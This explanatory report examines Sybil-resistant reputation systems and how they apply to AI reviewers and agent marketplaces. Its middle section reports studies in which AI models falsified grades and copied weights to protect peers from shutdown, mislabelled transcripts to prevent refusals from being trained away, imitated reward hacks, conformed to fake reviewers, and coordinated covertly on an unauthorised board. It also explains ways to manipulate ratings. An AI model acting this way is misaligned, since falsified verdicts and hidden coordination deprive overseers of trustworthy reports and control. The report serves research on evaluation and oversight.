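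Advogato also gave its members mixed reasons to vouch. Certifications were public, which encouraged care but made it awkward to give a friend a low rating. The site used the same certifications to decide whose diaries to show each reader, so people had a reason to certify entertaining writers. Levien (2009), in a later book chapter also called *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, concluded that the metrics had met their goals, but that a site gets good results only if it works as the mathematics assumes.

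### Graders that certify other graders

The company with 10,000 AI reviewers faces a similar problem if it can't test all of them by hand. Its engineers could test a few and let those certify the rest. None of the research above is about AI reviewers, so applying it to them is an inference. The company already knows from its register how many reviewers it has, but the flow theorem is still useful because it limits the number of bad identities, whether they are Sybils or separate faulty models.

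Suppose the engineers test 20 graders and give each a budget of 500 units. Each grader uses one unit for its own certificate and divides the other 499 among 20 second-level graders, about 25 each. Each second-level grader uses one unit for its own certificate and gives one unit to each of 24 more reviewers, which may review code but have no units left to certify anyone else. The engineers' 20 tests thus produce 10,000 reviewers. A mistaken second-level grader can admit at most 24 bad reviewers, and a mistaken first-level grader at most 499.

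If the company needs N reviewers and its engineers test h of them, one mistake by a tested reviewer admits at most N/h − 1 bad reviewers. For 10,000 reviewers, testing 100 instead of 20 lowers the limit from 499 to 99.

Ruderman's attack fails in this scheme because graders divide budgets they already hold, whereas Advogato recalculated each account's capacity from its distance to the seed. A bad grader can certify a mistaken voucher, but it gains nothing because any units it gives away come from its own budget.

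Some experimental evidence supports making trust shrink with distance. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) tested several kinds of decay on more than 150 weeks of interactions in MakerDAO, an organisation that runs on a blockchain. Making reputation shrink with each step from the seed greatly limited what an attacker could gain from extra accounts, but decay over time made the system more vulnerable. The company therefore shouldn't assume that expiry dates on certificates would also limit that gain.

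Nasrulin and colleagues also conjecture that no reputation system can at once resist Sybils, cover every kind of contribution and do without trusted parties. The company can easily give up the last property and rely on its engineers, whom it already trusts.

Budgets limit the damage from mistakes only if the mistakes are isolated. If the 20 tested graders are copies of one model, a faulty candidate that fools one will probably fool the others, much as the name "rms" fooled hundreds of people. If all 20 are fooled, their budgets together cover 20 × 499 = 9,980 reviewers, which is every reviewer the engineers did not test themselves. Smaller budgets would not help if the company still wants 10,000 reviewers, because the total has to stay the same. The company would do better to choose first-level graders that make different mistakes, or to have people test some of the reviewers further down.

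### What honest newcomers pay

Any budget that keeps out bad identities will also keep out some good ones. A grader with 24 units that finds 30 competent candidates must refuse six. An honest newcomer whose only contact has a budget of one cannot be admitted.

Part of this burden is unavoidable where accounts are easy to create. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) restates an older result that a cheat with a bad record can always return as a newcomer, so the system has to distrust all newcomers, even honest ones, until they have proved themselves. Prost also warns that limiting each account's actions is useless if anyone can freely open accounts, because an attacker can open more to get a larger allowance. Budgets that come from a seed don't have this problem, since a new account starts with nothing.

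Prost simulated a different defence, in which an author's rank depends on the lowest of several scores. An attacker who inflates one score gains nothing unless the others rise too. Networks of fake identities, groups that praised each other's work and mass-produced machine-generated papers all lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. But rank also became a less accurate guide to quality among honest accounts, presumably because a good author who is weak on one score drops as well. Prost has not built the system, and the simulation used artificial data, so it is evidence that resisting these attacks makes honest accounts' ranks less accurate, but not of how large the effect would be among real scientists. The simulation also measured harm to honest accounts only by misplaced ranks and did not count newcomers who were refused.

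The company can probably tolerate refusals more easily than an open network can. If it turns away a competent grader, it loses some reviewing capacity, which its engineers can make up by testing more graders themselves. In an open marketplace, the refused newcomer may be an honest agent from a small firm that knows nobody close enough to the seed to vouch for the agent.

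## Evidence that AI evaluators copy, favour or protect one another

The limits on trust graphs depend on how many honest evaluators an attacker can fool. These limits assume that an honest evaluator reports what it finds, and that one dishonest member doesn't make its neighbours dishonest. In experiments published in 2026, some AI models violated each assumption.

Suppose that a reviewer in the example company approves the change that counts a refund twice. Correlated error or collusion could explain this, and recent experiments suggest two more explanations, favour and imitation. A reviewer shows favour if its rating depends on whose work it is, for example if it approves the change only when it thinks a copy of itself wrote it. It imitates if it approves only after seeing another reviewer approve. It colludes with the writer if it describes the bug in its notes but reports that the code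 is fine, even if the two have never exchanged a message. Favour can be the motive for collusion, so one case may count as both.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

By 2023, researchers had examined whether AI judges favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated why in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own text from text by people or other models. The better a model was at this after training, the more strongly it preferred its own text.

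A model may rate its own work highly because it favours itself, because the work is better, or because it misses mistakes that it also makes when writing. Shared mistakes also inflate the scores a judge gives to other models from its own developer. To isolate favour, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what the judge is told about its author.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews experiments that come closer to this. Models agreed more often with peers whose persona matched their own, and adopted wrong answers more often from sources with a similar identity. This is only indirect evidence of favour in grading, because the experiments tested whose answers the models accepted. A model that accepts a similar peer's answers too easily might still grade that peer's code strictly.

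The company can hide the author's name from its reviewers. This would remove favour based on the name, but a reviewer might still recognise the style of a copy of itself, and any blind spots they share would remain.

### Scores altered to save a peer

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models protect each other from shutdown. The study used eight models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). In one scenario, a model scored 20 answers by a peer model, which would be removed if its score fell below a set threshold. The researchers designed the answers to fail. The grading model also learned how well it had worked with the peer, from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. This record gave the peer a trust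 score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer without being asked to. They put errors into their reports, interfered with the shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied the peer's weights elsewhere. They did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%. That maximum doesn't show how often models usually alter scores.

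According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately when they thought people were monitoring them but altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting peers, and that the models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents they read while working. A model that works out a failing score and reports a pass is colluding, probably because it favours the peer.

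Other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios they also found that models gave more protection to more cooperative peers. Protection rates were within 10 percentage points of the original figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup and could not reproduce its own published results, possibly because Google had since changed the model.

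The replication also cast doubt on the idea that AI models are loyal to other AIs in particular. One version replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly, so the models seem to respond to a colleague in trouble, whether human or AI.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding models' identities from the model that supervises them. If models protect people just as readily as they protect each other, hiding the history of the relationship and the consequences of a low score may be more important. This is an inference, since the replication did not test this remedy.

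### Labels changed to protect a behaviour

A judge can also change its verdict because it approves of what the other model did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies published by Anthropic, describes a test in which judges were given 18 transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI models, and others involved surveillance of citizens. The judge had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was "non-compliant".

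In one condition, the researchers told the judge that transcripts with this label would be used to train the refusals out of future models. In another, they told it only that it was a classifier in a training pipeline. They made 90 calls to each judge in each condition. The table gives the share of calls in which the judge wrongly chose "compliant".

| Judge | Told that the correct label would train refusals away | Not told how the label would be used |
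|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

The mistakes in the last column look more like correlated error than collusion. The judges tended to read the question loosely and count a refusal as obedience to some higher rule. This loose reading can't explain why the rate rose by 40 to 58 points when the researchers added a sentence about training. In their reasoning, judges often acknowledged the refusal, objected to the training, and then chose the wrong label. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" became the label that would count against a behaviour, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in only 3.3% of calls.

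This is collusion by the definition used here, although the judge and the judged model never communicated and nobody threatened to shut either of them down; valuing the same thing was enough. Arbel and colleagues propose grouping instances by shared goals, which would put these two models in the same group, though this is an inference because their proposal is about legal liability. Many people would sympathise with these refusals, but a judge that hides what it sees for a good cause might also hide it for a bad one.

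Judges from other companies gave the wrong label much less often, with rates ranging from 1.1% of calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters involving Claude models' values, so these lower rates don't show that the other judges are more honest in general.

Much of the effect depended on the wording. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut the Claude judges' wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3%, even when they had information about the training. Several of them often declined to give any label. This is much better for a company than a false approval, because the company can send the case to a person. But under the looser definition, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls, even with an official option to decline.

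These experiments did not test whether models protect a peer from shutdown, so they don't directly confirm Potter and colleagues' result. In both, however, the evaluator knew what its verdict would lead to. The example company could easily leave the consequences of a verdict out of its reviewers' instructions, although a capable reviewer might guess them.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

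AI models can copy one another without sympathy between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

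Agents that worked alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of imitation. The cheats in these teams arose on their own, so they were more likely to appear on problems that already tempted agents to cheat. In a cleaner experiment, Vaid planted the records. For the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases after seeing one, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%.

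The 44% starting rate seems to come largely from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs but never imitated it, and reported the faulty test every time.

One of the experiments is encouraging for monitoring by copies. Vaid had a gpt-5.6-luna reviewer check cheats before workers running the same model saw them. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172, so it could recognise this kind of cheat and showed almost no sign of covering for the cheater. But 172 workers then saw the cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them also cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass. Removing rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid has not tested this.

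To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 agents that were free to choose. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or to about 57 per network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

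If evaluators behave like this, the theorems about trust graphs are too optimistic. The flow theorem limits how many bad identities a given set of mistaken vouchers can admit, but it doesn't allow for honest members that start to cheat because a neighbour did. The close connections that SybilLimit relies on might even speed this up. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also each other's neighbours, although the experiment was too small to establish a difference. (Vaid's agents wrote code and did not certify each other, so applying the result to vouching is an inference.)

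Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. When honest agents in the networks pointed out the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted.

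Starting a new session also helped. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A company that starts a new reviewer instance for each change would lose useful experience but remove most of this bad influence.

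### Yielding to reviewers that never ran

A model may also copy a verdict falsely attributed to other models. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked three models to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a log. Every prompt also included a wrong answer. In some versions, the researchers told the model that named AI models would check its work, although they never ran these checkers. When they named two or more, they added that the checkers had already agreed on the wrong answer.

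The researchers placed the same kind of lookup task in background text from three benchmarks: software issues (SWE-bench), questions for general assistants (GAIA) and conversations (Multi-Challenge). The table gives the share of correct answers for some combinations.

| Model and background text | No checkers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
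| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the three models clearly became less reliable, but Shehata and Li's explanations are less convincing. They propose that a model's independence decays as social pressure grows and collapses at about two checkers. But two is also the smallest number at which the prompt included a statement that the checkers agreed, so the drop may have nothing to do with the number. Accuracy usually rose with more than two checkers, but the mix of brands also changed, which makes the results for different numbers of checkers hard to compare. Where all the checkers were of one brand, going from three to five lowered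 accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons on GAIA and Multi-Challenge, but never by more than 11 points on 100 items.

Shehata and Li also report that models find checkers from their own family especially persuasive. Gemini's results on GAIA are consistent with this, as it was right 64% of the time when it faced five Gemini checkers and 80% when it faced five GPT checkers. GPT-5.4 did worse with checkers from its own family than with Claude checkers on SWE-bench (29% against 47%), but better on GAIA (62% against 43%). Together, these results are only weak evidence that models favour their own family.

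Shehata and Li's most serious claim is that models work out the right answer and then deliberately report the wrong one, which would be close to collusion. They base it on a score for how many of the three facts a model cites in its reasoning, which stayed fairly high on SWE-bench while accuracy fell. But a model can cite the facts and still be persuaded that it has misread them. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 was always right with no checkers and right 53% of the time with five, yet its average score was the same in both cases. Shehata and Li accept that the score is uninformative there. It seems safer to say that the models imitate an announced verdict.

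This conformity may be a response to repetition rather than to other agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) repeated a wrong answer to six openly available models without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned a correct answer in 66.5% of cases, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked again. Shehata and Li's prompts contained the wrong answer even when there were no checkers, and the models then adopted it at most 2% of the time. But the announcement of an agreement probably repeated the wrong answer, so repetition could account for part of the drop.

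Other experiments do find that models respond to who agrees with whom. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models agreed more with a speaker after seeing other participants support that speaker. Evidence is mixed on whether a dissenting peer reduces conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites one study in which models conformed less when a few peers answered correctly, and another in which most models conformed more when they had a single correct ally.

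Even without settling this, the company can protect its panels by having each reviewer record a verdict before it sees any others, so that an early approval can't influence later verdicts. The reviewers will still make the errors they would have shared anyway, but they won't add to them by influencing one another.

### Instances that OpenAI meant to keep apart

Such a rule works only if the reviewers are isolated from each other. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each one to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.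 Some agents with the same task teamed up with what they called their exact duplicates.

The incident shows that instances can be in contact when their operator believes they are separate. It is not evidence that AI reviewers collude, because these agents were not reviewing each other's work. A register of sessions would have correctly listed the 1,200 agents as separate instances, but it would not have revealed that they were working together. Reviewers on a panel could also be in contact without the company that runs it knowing. If the company measures the correlation between reviewers while they are isolated, the result no longer applies once they can exchange notes.

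### What the experiments leave unmeasured

None of these studies gives a rate for ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models misbehave, then measured how often the models misbehaved in those scenarios. Vaid gave every agent in the main experiments a test that no honest solution could pass, and planted the first cheat in most of those experiments. The 94% and 85.6% figures therefore don't apply to the example company's 3,000 faulty changes a day. Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested, and they don't always mention that suspicion.

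Potter and colleagues' experiments also differ from code review in what the evaluating model knows about its peer. The grading model gave some protection even to uncooperative peers, but it had a record of working with them and knew that a low score could end their use. A code reviewer normally sees only a change, perhaps with a name attached, and has no reason to think that a rejection will harm anyone.

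A company could measure its own reviewers under these conditions. It would give them changes with known faults, vary only the stated author (for example a copy of the reviewer, another company's model or a person), and compare each reviewer's notes with its verdict. If a reviewer misses a fault whoever the stated author is, it has a blind spot. If it misses the fault only for some stated authors, it is showing favour. If it describes the fault in its notes but approves the change anyway, it is colluding. A colluding reviewer could also leave the fault out of its notes, and this method can't tell that from an honest miss.

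Such a test would have to be large to detect rare behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5%. To conclude with 95% confidence that a reviewer hides fewer than one fault in 1,000, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 faulty changes and find that it hid none of the faults.

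## Reputation among AI agents in open networks

A company that runs its own reviewers can count them. On an open network, strangers bring agents that hire, rate and recommend each other, and the Sybil problem returns in its original form. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, is an extreme case. Its agents posted, voted on each other's posts and collected a score called karma. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 per owner.

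Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have added millions more. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. One database record showed an agent with 502,223 karma and 18 followers. Wiz does not explain the karma figure, but such a figure would be unsurprising if votes were as easy to produce as accounts.

Owning many agents becomes an attack only when each agent's vote counts separately. Reid and colleagues' list of controls includes binding each agent to a human. On Moltbook, counting one vote per owner would have reduced 1.5 million voters to 17,000, since each owner had about 88 agents on average. But this requires an operator that knows who the owners are, and some networks deliberately have no such operator.

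### How ERC-8004 records identity and feedback

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering and rating agents, is meant for networks of this kind. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", for what the number measures. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on the blockchains in the study by May 2026.

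Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate it. In the tool library, this rule would stop Dan from vouching for himself under his own name, but he could still do it as Erin. A reviewer may attach evidence of a payment or a completed task, but the registry doesn't require or check it. Depending on the blockchain, between 95% and 100% of the feedback had no such evidence attached.

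The registry's summary function returns a plain average, and the numbers in it can be almost any size. If an agent has n ratings with average m, a single new rating v moves the average to any target t when

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but would not protect a typical agent, which has so few ratings that a single 100 raises its average above 90. The median fee for such a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains in the study, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

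The standard's designers expected this problem and warned in the specification against averaging everyone's feedback. The summary function requires a list of the reviewers whose feedback should be counted, so whoever asks for a score must, in effect, supply a trusted seed. The designers expected separate services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

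### How much of the feedback looks like Sybil feedback

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay its first fees, and the blockchain records which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding to its source and flagged reviewers that shared a source as possible Sybils. For some results the paper gives two slightly different calculations, which the table shows as a range.

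| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Feedback flagged | Rated agents with no feedback left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.6% | 37–41% | about 16% |
| BSC | 76 | 59.2% | about 96% | 72–78% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 93–95% | 87–89% |

On BSC, about 45 accounts wrote nearly all the feedback. On Base, most rated agents had no feedback except from flagged reviewers.

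For Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the score by a median of 7 or 11 points, depending on the calculation. The median drop was 15.9 points among the 144 of these agents that had a valid file and offered a service, which are the ones a buyer would be most likely to choose. On BSC and Base, the median score rose instead, so the flagged reviewers there were not simply inflating the scores of the agents they rated.

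Shared funding is also weaker evidence of common control than it looks. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that companies holding wallets for their customers' agents normally fund them all from one treasury. A hundred honest customers of such a company could look like one attacker with a hundred accounts.

The reviewers' behaviour is sometimes more convincing evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same program. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The flagging method excluded accounts whose first funds came from a program, so it probably missed these. The percentages in the table may be too high in some places and too low in others, but either way a buyer would be unwise to rely on the scores.

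### Counting payments instead of ratings

If ratings are nearly free, a natural alternative is to look at whom agents pay. Many agents use x402, a protocol for paying for each request to a service in a digital currency, usually USDC, which is worth a dollar. The payments appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can count them.

A payment to oneself costs almost nothing, since the money comes back. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days. They classed 21.2% as fictitious because the payer and payee were the same wallet or belonged to a closed group whose members paid only each other. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked accounts. Some of those may be a wallet company's ordinary internal transfers, but even these are not evidence of demand from independent buyers. The companies that relay x402 payments cover the fees, and Ling and colleagues calculated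 that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $356,000 in fees.

In *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose weighting each payment by the payer's reputation. Their method, TraceRank, starts with scores from outside sources, such as an account's trading record, and passes them from payers to the services they pay. One payment from a reputable account therefore helps a service more than payments from 10,000 customers with no reputation, which add nothing.

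That works only if the starting scores are sound, and TraceRank does not limit how much reputation one account can pass on. A service's score depends on the weighted average of its payers' scores. If a reputable account is the only customer of a new service, the service receives a fixed share of that account's score. If the account is also the only customer of a thousand other new services, each of them receives the same share. The flow and random-walk methods avoid this by making an account divide what it passes on. (This comparison follows from Shi and Joo's formula, but they do not make it themselves.)

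### Anduin

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, use maximum flow, as Levien did for Advogato, but replace acts of vouching with payments. Anduin's graph has buyers on one side and providers on the other, with a link wherever a buyer has paid a provider. To rate a provider that a particular buyer has never used, it works as follows:

1. Find the providers that the buyer has already paid, called its known providers.
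2. Find the other buyers that have paid at least one of them, called co-users.
3. Take the new providers that the co-users have paid as candidates.
4. For each candidate, treat the payments as pipes that run from the buyer to its known providers, then to the co-users and finally to the candidate. Each pipe is as wide as the amount paid.
5. Score the candidate by the largest flow that fits through the pipes.

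Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a weather service. One co-user has paid $8 each to the weather service and a new map service, and another has paid $1 to each. The two co-users could carry $9 to the map service, but only $4 can leave the buyer, so the map service's score is 4.

An attacker that wants its own provider recommended needs co-users. It can create buyer accounts freely, and their payments to its own provider cost only fees, because the money stays with the attacker. But to connect those accounts to the buyer, it has to pay the buyer's known providers, and that money is gone. If the attacker pays them m dollars in total, then

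score of the attacker's provider ≤ m

however many accounts share the payments. The reason is the same as for other flow limits, since everything that reaches the attacker must pass through pipes whose total width is m. An attack edge here is a payment to an honest provider, and its width is its price.

Plain maximum flow is a poor way to recommend providers, however, because many candidates reach the buyer's own limit and tie. Ramji and colleagues therefore offer two looser versions. The first adds up the flow through each co-user separately, which gives the map service a score of 5. The second, the amplified version, multiplies the capacity of each pipe leaving the buyer by the number of co-users that paid both the known provider and the candidate. There are two such co-users here, so the capacity of the $4 pipe rises to $8 and the score is 8. The bound of m holds for plain maximum flow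 and both looser versions.

To test the ratings, the researchers collected 157 days of x402 payments, a total of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million on 16 blockchains. They computed ratings from 90 days of data and examined the 813 buyers that paid an established provider for the first time in the following month. They then simulated an attacker and calculated the least it would have to spend to rank its provider first, or in the top five, on all 813 buyers' lists. For comparison, they used collaborative filtering, the standard method, which counts how many co-users have paid a candidate.

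| Rating | Ranked the buyer's actual next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Separate flows added up | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

The amplified version predicts about as well as collaborative filtering and is 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending. Ranking by number of payments seems even safer only because the top provider had received so many payments, and reaching tenth place under that method costs just $848.

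The 20% figure is an average over a market in which a few buyers do most of the spending. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. For a top-five place on everyone's list, the advantage over collaborative filtering falls from 23 times to 12 times.

The prediction results also warrant caution. Ramji and colleagues removed payments that accounts made to themselves but not payments within linked groups, which Ling and colleagues found to be the majority on Base. Some of the "buyers" may therefore have been choosing providers that belonged to their own operator. Ramji and colleagues all worked at Circle, the company that issues USDC, when they did the research, and Circle has an interest in showing that payment records are useful. No real attacker has yet tried to beat the system.

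The most important assumption is that the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers. Suppose the attacker does own one, and the buyer once paid that provider $1. The attacker's false buyers can then pay the provider too, losing only the fees. Under the amplified version, a thousand of them raise the capacity of the buyer's $1 link to $1,000, so an accomplice could get a score of 1,000 for about $34 in fees. Under plain maximum flow, the accomplice's score could not exceed 1. These figures follow from Anduin's definitions and its assumed fee of 1.7 cents, but Ramji and colleagues do not discuss this case. The amplified version does best in the tests, but a single cheap sale could undermine it, and an attacker could probably make that sale on a network where agents try many services.

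*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to limit losses rather than to rank providers. The system allows a payment only if enough unused trust runs from the buyer to the provider, and it reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the result. Bad feedback uses up the trust permanently. Honest buyers together can therefore never have more at risk than the total trust they have extended to dishonest providers, and this limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 Sybils. The system needs a set of honest accounts to start from. A provider could also earn a large amount of trust by behaving well and then cheat, but it could gain no more than that amount.

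### Rankings based on competence

Payments show which agents others use, but not how well they work. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC that tries to measure both. Agents that call other agents regularly report how many calls they made, how many succeeded, and the quality, speed, cost and risk of the results. The method computes one PageRank-style score from usage, x, and another from competence, y, and combines them as

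xᵖ y¹⁻ᵖ

where p, between 0 and 1, sets how much usage counts. Because the scores are multiplied, an agent that is popular but unreliable ranks low.

The competence reports come from the callers, though, and an attacker can control the callers. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest auditing a random 1% to 5% of the reported relationships. An audit can compare the caller's report with the other agent's count of calls. That would expose a caller that invented calls to a stranger, but not two Sybils that really called each other and agree on the number.

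They also propose flagging tight groups of agents whose calls to each other suddenly increase. This assumes that an attacker's accounts support each other openly, as Dan's do. The fake accounts on Renren did not form such groups, and honest agents starting a joint project might. In Krishanamachari and Rajesh's simulations, the Sybils were also slower and riskier than the average agent, so a ranking that rewards speed and safety can easily push them down. An attacker that runs a good model behind all its accounts would not have this weakness.

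*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that tests competence directly. Models in the network answer questions and rank each other's answers. A newcomer must first pass tests in the subjects it claims to know and put its reputation at stake. Passing the tests takes computing power, which is meant to make extra identities harder to create. This is a resource test of the kind Douceur analysed, so a party with more computing power can still create more identities. The tests do keep out incompetent accounts, which neither payments nor friendships can do, but copies of one good model would all pass and would share the same blind spots.

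An accepted model's influence then depends partly on how closely it agrees with the consensus. If copies of one model make up most of a group, they determine the consensus, and a different model that correctly disagrees with them would lose influence. This is an inference, since Larin and colleagues tested a group of varied models. In that group, peer ranking scored 85.9% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote.

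### Why payment helps, and what it leaves out

Trust-graph defences need links that an attacker can't easily create, and agents have no long friendships to supply them. In a market, payments to unrelated parties can substitute for trust, because everyone's money is limited and splitting it among a thousand accounts doesn't create more.

An attack may cost less than Anduin's figures, because the attacker gets something in return for its payments. If it buys data that it needed anyway, its attack edges are free. A known provider could also agree to secretly refund most of the money.

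A payment is also weak evidence about quality. *A402* (2026), which proposes a replacement for x402, points out that x402 buyers pay before they receive the result. In Ramji and colleagues' data, 51% of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, so about half of the links show only that the buyer was willing to try the provider once. Repeat business is better evidence. Predictions improved when the researchers weighted links by the number of different days on which a buyer had paid, and the amplified version then ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. An attacker can also spread payments over several days, but the attack then takes longer.

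Even a long record of repeat business is weak evidence of whether an agent is safe. A cost of $291 may deter someone who hopes to earn a few cents per request from a buyer, but it will not deter someone who wants that buyer's agent to hand over passwords or run malicious code, because that attacker's gain doesn't depend on the price of the service. Attackers do have such opportunities, since agents on Moltbook sent each other working access keys for OpenAI's services in private messages.

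Payments can also mislead when the provider isn't malicious. If many of the buyers are copies of one model, they may all choose the same flawed provider, and Anduin would treat their payments as support from separate customers. A code-reviewing agent that overlooked the double refund could keep such customers for months, because its reviews would arrive on time, cost little and look correct to buyers that would miss the same error.

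## What a small amount of trusted checking achieves

Customers that share a blind spot cannot find it by comparing their experiences. A person could find it by testing the reviewing agent on changes with known faults. But people's time is expensive, so some researchers have tried to keep evaluators honest without any trusted answers, by rewarding them based on how their reports compare.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

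Economists call this approach peer prediction. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 2005. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that the 2005 version required the designer to know in advance how the evaluators' observations were correlated. Some later versions avoid this requirement by giving each evaluator several tasks. A "payment" can be money, points or, for a model in training, the reward that training increases.

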